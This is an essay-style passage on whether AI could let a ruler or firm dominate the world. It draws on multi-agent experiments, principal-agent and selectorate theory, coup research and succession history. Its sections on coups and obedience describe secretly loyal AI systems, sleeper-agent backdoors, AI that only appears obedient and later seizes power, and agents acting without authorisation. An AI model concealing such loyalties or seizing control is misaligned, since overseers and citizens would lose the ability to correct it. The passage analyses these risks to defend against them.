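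Patel also expects the copies to pool what they learn. A human chief executive sees filtered reports, whereas a central AI might learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision its copies took part in. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. The central system could absorb the copies' knowledge through written summaries or direct changes to its parameters. If changing the parameters worked well, it would do more than any reporting system, because the centre would acquire skills as well as facts.

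Finally, Patel thinks the copies would stop relying on words. A neural network passes information between its layers as long lists of numbers, called latent representations. If one copy could send these lists straight to another, he argues, there would be almost no miscommunication. But he suggests in a footnote that firms may want to keep communication in discrete symbols, such as words, because a narrow channel forces the sender to work out what is important.

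Sending everything without loss does not help if the receiver cannot use it all. A central AI with a million copies would receive a million streams of experience. It could give these far more attention than a human executive could, and Patel imagines a firm spending $100 billion a year on computing for its central AI alone. But unless the AI could learn from all the streams at once, it would still have to select and summarise, which would cause some control loss.

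The advantages also depend on the copies being alike. Models from different developers generally have different internal representations, so one could not directly read another's. A bloc of different AI systems would probably have to communicate in ordinary language or in a format they had agreed on. They might also interpret the same instruction differently, since they would not be copies of the same file. They could still read and write much faster than people, but Patel's strongest claims would not apply to them.

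Patel uses Coase to argue that automated firms will be much larger than today's, because AI would make internal coordination very cheap. This does not quite follow, because Coase's limit depends on the difference between the cost of organising work inside the firm and the cost of using the market. AI agents that can find suppliers, compare offers and draft contracts in seconds would lower market costs too, so firms would grow only if internal costs fell by more.

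### The need for an outside test

Part of Patel's argument comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who suggested that excellent companies do not take over every industry because a company consists of people and cannot copy itself. Patel replies that an AI company could. But he also reports Gwern's objection that planning inside an organisation needs some measure of success from outside it, which for a firm is profit and loss. A division can meet all its internal targets while making something nobody wants, and the firm finds out when customers stop buying. The larger the firm, the more inaccurate its internal measures can become before anyone outside corrects them.

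The objection is especially serious for an actor that wants to dominate the world. Competition exposes a company's mistakes, and a state at war soon learns whether its weapons work. An actor that had defeated or absorbed all its rivals would have lost this source of correction. Identical managers would add to the problem because they are likely to share blind spots, so agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who reached the same view separately.

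Patel answers that better AI may shift the balance in the centre's favour. A firm might run an evolutionary process among its departments, giving more money and computing power to those that do well. A world ruler could do something similar, or let his subjects go on trading and watch the prices. Some mistakes would also still show up without competitors, because crops would fail or bridges would collapse. These methods could replace much of what competition does, provided that the centre chose good measures and took bad results seriously.

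AI would weaken some parts of Hayek's argument more than others. If AI systems did the work, their knowledge would be stored in files, so an AI shipper's sense of which steamers had room would be available to every other copy. Cheap sensors and recordings could also capture much of what human workers never write down. But some knowledge does not exist until people have to choose. A farmer may not know how much his field is worth to him until someone offers to buy it, and before then a machine could only predict his answer, however much it had recorded.

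Domination may not require that kind of knowledge. Hayek explained why central planning wastes resources, but a wasteful ruler can still be in control. The Soviet Union planned its economy for about sixty years, with all the problems Hayek described, and the Communist Party held power for nearly all of that time. A dominating actor could also leave most of the economy to markets and intervene only where it cared about the result. To stay in power, it would mainly have to notice threats and stop them. Waste matters more while the actor still has rivals, because it may fall behind those that run their economies better.

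### How teams of AI agents perform

Researchers can now test some of this on teams of AI agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 among the strongest. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose results a program simply joined together;
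- a centralised team, in which one agent divided up the work and checked it;
- a decentralised team, whose members debated until they agreed;
- a hybrid team, with a central agent and some direct contact between the others.

Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps, so a team had to divide among its members the steps that a single agent could use alone. The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

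| Task set | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Teams did very well at financial analysis because the work divides easily. A single agent had to search news and company filings one after another and covered too little, whereas several agents could search in parallel. Centralised teams raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.63. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, and dividing the task among agents hindered the work. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and finished. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both facts were instantly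 available, and used up its budget on messages.

Central checking reduced the spread of mistakes. By one measure, an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, independent teams multiplied errors by 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4. But measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. However, their statistical model accounts for only 37% of the variation in results, and they used just 20 tasks per combination for software and command-line work, so small differences on those tasks may be due to chance.

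The experiments are a fair test of efficiency because the budgets were equal, but they are a poor guide to what a rich actor could achieve. A government that wants to read every message in a country does not care whether a thousand agents use fifteen times as much computing as one, as long as the work gets done. The experiments are more informative about tasks that cannot be divided. Extra agents may add little to these tasks, however many the actor can afford, because each has to wait for the previous one to finish.

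The computing that agent teams need may also limit their size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text agents processed while building applications. The amount per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. This shows when adding agents becomes wasteful, but not when it stops improving the software. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes studying agent teams as economists study firms, which have both benefits and drawbacks of scale. The reversal at about eight agents is what one would expect from that approach.

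The best-known study of how teams of AI agents fail is Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the researchers collected over 1,600 records of agent teams at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. Some came from bad system design, some from misunderstandings between agents and some from poor checking of results. The researchers concluded that better models alone would not be enough, since even organisations of capable people fail when badly structured. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which describes the study as covering five frameworks and 150 tasks, adds that clearer roles and better management of the agents were not enough either.

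*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same 14 categories to its own agents, and its figures suggest a more hopeful reading. Agents repeated steps they had already done in 15.7% of cases, acted against their own stated reasoning in 13.2% and ignored the task's instructions in 11.8%. A single weak agent could also make these common mistakes, and more capable models should make them less often. Few of the failures looked like Bartlett's garbled messages, with agents withholding information from one another in only 0.8% of cases and ignoring another agent's input in 1.9%.

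Teams of AI agents can still fail in some of the ways that large offices do. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that had to estimate the probability of an outcome. In one case, an agent had the right answer but dropped it after the others criticised it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned thin evidence from the earlier ones into a confident estimate without checking it. These are single cases, so they do not show how common such failures are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does not show this either, because it classifies only discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

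None of these experiments tested the firm that Patel imagines. The agents mostly exchanged written messages and did not merge what they had learned into a shared model. The teams were also tiny compared with a government. Still, the results count against the simpler idea that enough copies of a good model automatically make a good organisation. At present, agents add most when the work splits into separate parts and someone checks the results. Much of the work of watching a population splits up more easily than planning a war, since one agent can read one person's messages without knowing what the others are reading.

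### A person in charge of the machines

An AI system that ruled through its own copies could have bandwidth at the centre limited only by the number of chips it had to run on. A president or dictator with obedient AI would still be limited by how much one human brain can take in. Patel sees the same difficulty in the automated firm he describes. The AI managers would know almost everything about the business, while the shareholders would know as little as they do today and would find it harder than ever to tell whether the managers were serving them.

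A brain implant would probably not help much. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to give people a brain connection fast enough to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through it at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work as well. They think the limit is how fast people think, which a faster connection would not change.

A ruler could instead give brief orders and let AI systems work out the details. Zheng and Meister give the example of a paralysed person with a robotic suit. If the robot can predict what she is likely to want, she doesn't have to control each joint and can get a drink by saying two or three words. Similarly, a dictator might tell his AI systems to keep the provinces quiet and leave millions of decisions to them. The better they could predict his wishes, the less of his bandwidth each decision would need.

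He would then know very little about what the AI systems were doing in his name. He could have some of them check the others' work, or ask for a summary and follow up on anything that looked odd. But he could personally inspect only a tiny sample, about one page in 2,600 if the machines produced a million pages a day, and he would have to trust them for the rest.

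## Delegation and the people a ruler depends on

Rulers have always had to trust the people who act for them. Even honest officials lose information as they pass it up and down a hierarchy. Officials also have their own aims, and they can shirk, take bribes, falsify reports, refuse orders or join a revolt.

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume asked why so many people submit so easily to so few. The governed always have more force than their governors, so he concluded that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". By this he mainly meant people's belief that a government is useful to them and has a right to rule. Even a tyrant depends on opinion. Hume wrote that a Roman emperor or an Egyptian sultan might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards as men, by their opinion. Such guards sometimes turned on their rulers.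 In AD 193 the praetorian guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. In 1250 the mamluks, the slave soldiers of Egypt, killed their sultan and took power.

A ruler who governs by fear still depends on other people. Hume pointed out that one man can harm few people with his own strength, so people fear a tyrant because they expect others to carry out his threats. Those others may obey him because they, too, fear what others would do to them on his orders.

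Hume's argument assumes that force comes from people, who can withhold it. An army of machines that obeyed one person would break that assumption.

### The price of loyalty

This is the principal-agent problem, and a simple model shows how an agent's different aims and private knowledge combine to cause it. Suppose a governor earns *b* more a year than he could in any other job, and someone offers him a bribe worth *g*. The ruler catches a bribe-taker with probability *p* and dismisses him without the year's extra pay. An honest governor gets *b*. A corrupt one gets *g*, and also keeps *b* if he escapes, so on average he gets *g* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Honesty pays if

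b ≥ g / p

If a ruler catches one bribe-taker in ten, he has to pay officials a premium of ten times the bribe to keep them honest. If he catches nine in ten, 1.1 times is enough. AI that read all the accounts and messages could therefore make delegation much cheaper, even if people still held every post. But this calculation assumes the ruler will still be in power to punish disloyalty. An officer who joins a coup escapes punishment if it succeeds, so the ruler has to identify him beforehand.

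A ruler needs the loyalty of only some people. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out selectorate theory. The selectorate, S, is the set of people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest set whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a military dictatorship W may be a few dozen officers, and in a large democracy it is millions of voters.

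The theory's main claim is that leaders with larger winning coalitions put more effort into good public policy. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on keeping his supporters happy. With 50 supporters, he can give each one $20 million. With 20 million supporters, he can give each one only $50, so he does better by spending the money on roads or schools that all of them use.

The ratio of the number of supporters a ruler needs (W) to the size of the selectorate they are drawn from (S) affects how loyal they are. A general who helps a challenger take power may then be replaced by the new ruler. If the challenger needs 50 supporters and picks them at random from a selectorate of 5,000, the general has a 1% chance of keeping his place. Members of a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate therefore have good reason to stay loyal to their current ruler.

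This reasoning is persuasive, but the statistics behind it are in dispute. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the theory's defenders used a method with omitted variable bias, so it may attribute effects to coalition size that have other causes. The theory's originators published new tests in reply the same year.

If machines did the work of the coalition a ruler needs to stay in power, the size of that coalition (W) would fall below any value in the historical data. A ruler who needed nobody's support would have no political reason to reward cronies or build schools for the public, though he might still do either out of kindness or vanity.

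### Fifty people and one order

Some orders need many people to act at once. Suppose a president wants to dissolve parliament by force, that 50 people must each comply, and that each refuses with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or 0.5%. Now suppose copies of one obedient AI fill all 50 posts and judge the order in the same way. They comply or refuse together, so with the same 10% chance of refusal the president gets his way 90% of the time.

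The comparison overstates the advantage of using machines, because few plots need every participant. If this one could survive five refusals, it would go ahead about 62% of the time with human officials. A bigger problem with the comparison is that people do not make such decisions independently.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh thinks a coup is closer to a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with accounts that treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, which the more popular side wins. In Singh's account, officers do not want to fire on their comrades or end up on the losing side, so each tries to guess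 what the rest will do. Plotters seize the radio station early because it lets them tell the whole army that they have already won.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, an AI researcher, describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait. Each commander notices that nobody objects and concludes that the others have agreed.

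Officials are more likely to all comply when they share expectations about whether a coup will succeed. Suppose that half the time the 50 officials think it will succeed, and each refuses with probability 0.002. The other half of the time they doubt it, and each refuses with probability 0.198. The average refusal rate is still 0.1, but all 50 now comply about 45% of the time, about ninety times as often as when they decided independently.

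Expectations about who will win do not explain every case. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, mentions the 2016 attempt against President Erdogan of Turkey, which failed although soldiers had taken over the state broadcaster and CNN Turk. In Ghana in 1967, middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters, apparently more out of loyalty to the government than because they expected it to win. Rabinowitz also suggests that plotters may find it easier to spread a convincing message when the government is already unpopular. But the Soviet coup of August 1991 fits Singh's theory quite well, because it collapsed even though all the high-ranking officers supported it.

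A dictator who replaced soldiers with machines would have fewer people who might refuse a criminal order. He would also be much safer from coups, which have removed many dictators. A false radio announcement that a coup was succeeding might persuade soldiers to join it, but obedient machines would keep following the dictator's orders whichever side seemed likely to win.

### Workers who all want the same thing

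Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that firms and states would grow larger if their members all had the same aims. Many industries reward size, since large firms spread their fixed costs over more sales and networks become more useful as more people join. But companies eventually stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Ten people form 45 pairs, for example, while a hundred form 4,950. Wei Dai thinks most of this cost arises because people want different things. Firms have to audit their staff, staff spend effort on looking good, and both withhold useful information. If every worker were an AI that wanted what the chief executive wanted, nearly all of this cost would disappear.

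Monopoly pricing shows how private information wastes resources even between honest businesses. Suppose a part costs $2 to make, and one customer would pay up to $10 for it and another up to $5. The seller can't ask them what they would pay, because both would name a low figure. It would make $8 from one sale at $10 or $6 from two sales at $5, so it charges $10. The second customer goes without a part that is worth $3 more to that customer than it costs to make. If copies of one AI ran all three businesses, they could tell one another the truth, and the second sale would go ahead.

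Wei Dai takes this reasoning to its limit and sees no reason why copies of a single AGI controlling the whole economy wouldn't be the most efficient arrangement. He expects some countries to notice this and put all their productive resources under one AGI, which might obey a supreme leader. Such a country's success against its rivals would depend on much besides efficiency. Bostrom had made a similar point about loyal parts in *Superintelligence*. He added that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe, so it could keep a long-term plan secret more easily than a human organisation.

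The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but discussed several doubts with Wei Dai in the comments under the essay. When Shah had worked in large companies, he had wanted what the company wanted, but its plan was too big and complicated to understand, and shared aims do not solve that problem. Wei Dai replied that a firm with loyal managers could run each division like a separate company and step in only when divisions could gain by cooperating. Shah worried that a division inside one huge firm might have no competitor to reveal its failures, but he came to agree that differing aims cause more trouble than the other problems.

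Wei Dai is not certain of this, because the economist Robin Hanson told him that people whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly. Kim and colleagues' tests of teams of AI agents give Hanson's claim some support. The agents had no salaries or careers to protect, yet every kind of team tested did worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft.

Efficiency may not decide how large firms become, either. Shah points out that governments block mergers that companies want, so he is less worried about a giant company than about a state whose people have lost control of it. Wei Dai accepts that voters' fear of concentrated power would restrain some countries, but expects those countries to fall behind. He also recalls that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, and takes this as a warning about predictions from theory, including his own.

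The argument is strongest for an actor made of copies, provided the copies share one aim, and much weaker for a bloc of different AI systems. Shah noted that separate AI services, each built for its own task, would probably have principal-agent problems with one another, and Wei Dai agreed.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Wei Dai imagines leaders centralising control to increase output, whereas Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, deals with leaders who want power for themselves. It covers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The report identifies three risk factors.

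One risk is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Robots would have whatever loyalties their designers gave them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the designers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. Nobody needs to be planning a coup at that stage. Davidson says in the interview that programming military robots to follow the commander-in-chief might be entirely legal under current US law.

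Another risk factor is secret loyalty. A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks an executive of the company that builds the AI is most likely to benefit. Today many people work on each model, and one of them would probably notice a secret loyalty. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, few people may be left to notice, and a compromised system could pass its loyalty on to later systems, eventually including those the army uses. Davidson is unsure that this would work. Armies already look for foreign spies and for hidden flaws in what they buy, and keeping a large and complicated military system under one person's hidden control might be too difficult.

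The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful AI. If everyone had equally good AI advisers and hackers, the plotters' opponents could use theirs to resist. But developers have most reason to restrict the most dangerous abilities. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Anthropic gave access to a small set of customers and to organisations, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, that would use the model to repair important systems. This kept the model away from criminals, but it also let one private company choose who could defend themselves with it.

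These factors strengthen one another. A president with exclusive access to the best AI could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, or which officials stood in his way. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". Nobody has a better way to estimate it, because no past coup involved comparable technology.

### Whether the machines would obey

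A ruler who replaced his guards with AI would still depend on something whose loyalty he could not see. He might judge a general by his years of service, his family ties and what he stood to lose, but he would mostly have test results to judge an AI system. Researchers at Anthropic have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until their input indicates that a particular year has arrived, and then misbehave. Forethought judged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, but would become much more sophisticated as AI improved. Detection methods would improve too, so it is uncertain whether a ruler could discover such deception in future systems.

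In ordinary use, the leading models of 2026 follow most of their instructions. But AI agents still sometimes do things nobody has authorised, and no developer can guarantee how a model will behave in a situation unlike those in its training and tests. A coup would be such a situation, and a would-be dictator could not rehearse it with real stakes. Forethought considers a plotter whose AI only appears obedient. His coup might succeed, but his rule would last only until the AI systems seized power for themselves, as the mamluks did.

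Copies of an AI model also tend to fail together. If one human officer in fifty is a traitor, the other forty-nine can arrest him. But a hidden flaw in a model would be in all fifty copies, and they would all pass the same tests.

The ruler would also come to depend on a new set of people, those who train the models, guard the files that contain them, run the data centres and make the chips. In selectorate theory's terms, these people would join the winning coalition, and they would be harder to replace than infantry officers. Secret loyalties threaten a ruler as much as they threaten his subjects, because a president whose army runs on one company's AI has to trust that company's chief executive. As a protection against coups, Davidson suggests that one developer's system might control a robot while another developer's system could shut it down. A nervous president might want this arrangement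 for his own safety, but it would give two companies a veto over his army.

Obedient AI reduces a person's principal-agent problem only as far as he can verify its obedience, and at present he could verify very little. An AI system acting through its own copies would be in a somewhat better position because it would not have to rely on human engineers to give its agents the right aims, but it would still need to verify that the copies shared its aims.

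### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could also train AI to refuse. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and decline to help with coups, especially when they work for governments and armies. Copies of such a system would all refuse at once, so the president could not dismiss the reluctant ones and promote the rest, as he might with the 50 officials, or win them over by claiming that everyone else had already agreed.

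Refusal alone might not be enough, however. Davidson points out that a plotter could succeed with 10% of the armed forces if the other 90% did nothing during the confusion. The Ghanaian officers who ended the 1967 coup attempt arrested the plotters as well as refusing to join them. Machines could provide that kind of check only if they were free to act against a leader without orders, and few people would want an army that might arrest an elected president because of its own reading of the constitution.

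Somebody also has to decide what counts as unlawful. Forethought discusses three ways of settling unclear cases, and each could go badly wrong.

- The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the law or its instructions. The authors might then have intentions that nobody else could find in the text.
- It could defer to a court or committee. If a supreme court claimed the right to run the whole government today, soldiers would probably ignore it. Machines trained to obey the court would not.
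- It could decide for itself which reading is reasonable. It might then act on a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

Davidson suggests that AI should predict how supreme court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Judges who joined a plot would then gain nothing by it, but whoever trained the AI would have to teach it what good faith means.

For now, the developer mostly decides how its AI should behave. It describes that behavior in a document, often called a model spec, and trains the AI to match. For military AI, Forethought wants several independent parties to see the full document, including legislators from all the major parties. It also wants armies to buy from more than one supplier and to organize their chains of command so that no single person can direct enough machines for a coup. Forethought argues that a government could not change a supplier's terms of service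 on its own. This seems optimistic, since a determined president could threaten the supplier or find a more willing one.

A patient leader might not need to break the law. In an executive coup, an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power. Davidson's main example is Venezuela. Leaders who do this often change the law or appoint friendly judges first, and AI that faithfully followed the law would then follow the new law.

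AI that obeyed the law too strictly could also block changes that people would later value. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson had thought that sensibly written rules would leave enough room for change, but he conceded that even careful ones might not. He added that a country that automates its army will have settled such questions, whether or not anyone thought about them.

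### The work that still needs people

In 2026 no government could run its army, police, power stations or factories without people. Drones have done much of the killing in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but soldiers launch and mostly steer them, and infantry hold the ground. Forethought cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1, but adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. Office work is closer to automation, though OpenAI's agents still cannot finish most longer research tasks without help.

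A ruler would benefit a good deal even if machines could replace only some of the people he depends on. If the president in the earlier example needed only 10 people instead of 50, and each still had an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance of all of them complying would rise from 0.5% to 35%. With 5 people, it would be 59%. He also wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other units from intervening.

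Keeping power takes far more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because discontent was so widespread. The soldiers could not run the country while everyone else was unwilling to cooperate, but a ruler with enough capable machines could have.

How a ruler treats his people may depend on whether he needs their work. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, study leaders who face a threat of revolution. Such a leader can restrict freedom of assembly and information to make it harder for rebels to organise, or provide more public goods to give people less reason to rebel. His choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. Forethought observes that governments funded by oil or minerals often become less accountable than those funded by taxes on their citizens,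 and it expects a similar effect if most revenue comes from AI companies.

Someone who wanted to dominate the world would have to solve these problems in every country. He would need local people to police and supply each place until machines could do the work. The British relied on Indian soldiers in a similar way to hold India, and a large part of that army mutinied in 1857.

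## Physical fragility and lifespan

A human ruler has only one body, even if every official and soldier obeys him. An enemy might kill him at any time, and if none does, he will eventually die of old age. Guards and caution can make murder less likely, but no ruler has yet found a way to stop ageing.

### Why strength does not make a ruler safe

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either through a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. Greater strength therefore doesn't make anyone safe, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Hobbes was describing life without a government, and his remedy was for everyone to submit to a sovereign who would keep the peace. But the sovereign can be killed too, and walls that would stop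 an army don't protect him from a servant with a knife.

It is harder to say how much changes when a ruler dies this way. After Abraham Lincoln's murder in 1865, the British politician Benjamin Disraeli claimed that assassination had never changed the history of the world. Looking at what happened after famous murders can't settle the question, because people tend to attack leaders in troubled times, when a country might have changed anyway. To get around this problem, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassinations with failed attempts in *Hit or Miss?* (2007), a draft of a study published in final form in 2009.

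Jones and Olken searched the archives of three American newspapers for attacks, other than coups, on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. Their main results use only the 251 cases in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb. Whether the leader survives such an attack is largely a matter of luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him, because bad weather had stopped him from flying to Berlin and he had to catch a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, and killed several bystanders. In the year before the attack, the countries whose leaders died were much like those whose leaders survived, except for somewhat different population sizes.

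An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy after an assassination than after a failed attempt. If the autocrat had been in power for a long time, the difference was 20 points. Countries whose autocrat had died were still 19 points more likely to be democracies ten years later, though most of the difference had disappeared after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no measurable effect on institutions. Jones and Olken also found weak evidence that a leader's death made large wars 25 points less likely to continue, so a conqueror's death partway through a war might help end it.

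These figures compare successful attempts with failed ones, so some of the difference could come from dictators who survive an attack and become more repressive. Jones and Olken think the deaths account for most of the difference, but they call this part of their analysis more speculative. They also conclude that trying to kill an autocrat does little on average to bring about democracy, since about three-quarters of attempts fail.

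A leader's death threatens a system only to the extent that the system depends on that leader, and democracies depend less on individual leaders than dictatorships do. Assassins have killed four American presidents, and each time the vice-president took over under the same constitution. Even without AI, an institution that tried to dominate the world would therefore be much less fragile than a dictator.

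Assassination is also a fairly small risk in any one year. Jones and Olken estimate that a national leader's annual chance of dying this way was nearly 1% in the 1910s and had fallen below 0.3% by the early 2000s. If the risk stayed at 0.3%, the chance of escaping assassination for *t* years would be

0.997ᵗ

If a ruler's risk of assassination stayed at about 0.3% a year, the chance of escaping it would be 97% over a decade, 74% over a century and 5% over a thousand years. Few rulers would lose much of a normal lifespan to assassins, but an assassin would almost certainly kill a ruler who stopped ageing and hoped to reign for millennia.

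### Succession in the Soviet Union and China

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks natural death was a much bigger problem for the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), discusses totalitarian states, which try to control almost every part of their subjects' lives. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died and faced no serious threat from within, but their successors changed course.

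Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The colleagues who later removed him stopped public discussion of the party's crimes but did not bring back mass murder. As the leadership aged, the party found it harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. In 1985 it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escaped his control, and the Soviet Union collapsed six years later. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death in 1976. He effectively returned farming to private hands and began moving toward a market economy.

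Caplan attributes the changes in the Soviet Union and China to their new leaders rather than to economic failure. He argues that the regimes were most secure when their performance was worst. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people without losing control, and conditions were comparatively good by the time reform began. He thinks the new leaders could have continued the old policies but were unwilling to accept the loss of lives and wealth. A stricter party could have considered only hardliners for the top job, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

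Caplan's account depends on what the successors knew about freer countries as well as on the deaths that brought them to power. Senior officials knew that people in those countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A totalitarian state can keep such knowledge out by cutting itself off, but then it falls behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule would be much more stable if it covered the whole world, because future leaders would have nothing to compare it with. Succession would therefore be less dangerous for a dominating actor after it had won than while it was still competing.

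The evidence for this is thin. Caplan admits that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation, because events in each country affected the others. North Korea partly fits his theory, because he names it as a state that cut itself off. But power there passed from father to son in 1994 and 2011, and the regime did not soften as those in Moscow and Beijing did. A leader's death may endanger a regime mainly when the succession is unsettled.

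### How kings arranged for their own deaths

In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that because rulers are mortal, people need an "artificial eternity of life" for the state, meaning a rule of succession. Without one, a country ruled by a single man would return to war whenever its ruler died.

A dictator's mortality can cause trouble well before he dies. The political scientist Myron Rush wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that every personal dictatorship will eventually have a succession crisis, and that the expectation of this crisis affects the dictator's rule. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain why in *Delivering Stability*. Powerful supporters stay loyal partly because they expect rewards. If an ageing ruler has no heir, he cannot promise that anyone will reward them after he dies, so they start preparing for a struggle over the succession. If he names an heir, he gives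 that person a reason to remove him and the standing to do it, which political scientists call the crown-prince problem.

The economist Gordon Tullock suggested that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, largely solves both problems, because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election, usually by nobles choosing within a royal family, and with agnatic seniority, under which the ruler's eldest brother inherits. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic enemies murdered them or forced them out, or if they died in a civil war.

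| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between ruler and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

The raw figures probably exaggerate the benefit of primogeniture, because it seems to have spread while thrones were becoming safer anyway. A study by Manuel Eisner, which Kokkonen and Sundell cite, found that murders of European monarchs fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for the date, whether there was a parliament and several other factors, and still found a substantially lower risk under primogeniture. By 1801 every European monarchy in their data had either adopted it or fallen to foreign enemies.

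Other research on the same period supports this. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) studied the natural deaths of monarchs in 28 states over 800 years, because the timing of such deaths is largely a matter of chance. It found that a succession substantially raised the risk of civil war, but much less where the throne was hereditary. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that the alternatives to primogeniture had the advantage of producing adult kings who were readier for battle. Primogeniture could put a child or a fool on the throne. Rousseau thought people had accepted that risk to avoid disputes over the choice of a good king.

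A good rule of succession therefore keeps a state together after its ruler dies. It does much less to ensure that the next ruler shares the last one's goals, and Stalinism and Maoism ended because later rulers had different goals.

### What ending ageing would do for dictators

The average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, according to an analysis by the futurist Anders Sandberg that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite in *AGI and Lock-in*. In 2023 the paper described his results as forthcoming, so readers could not yet check the details.

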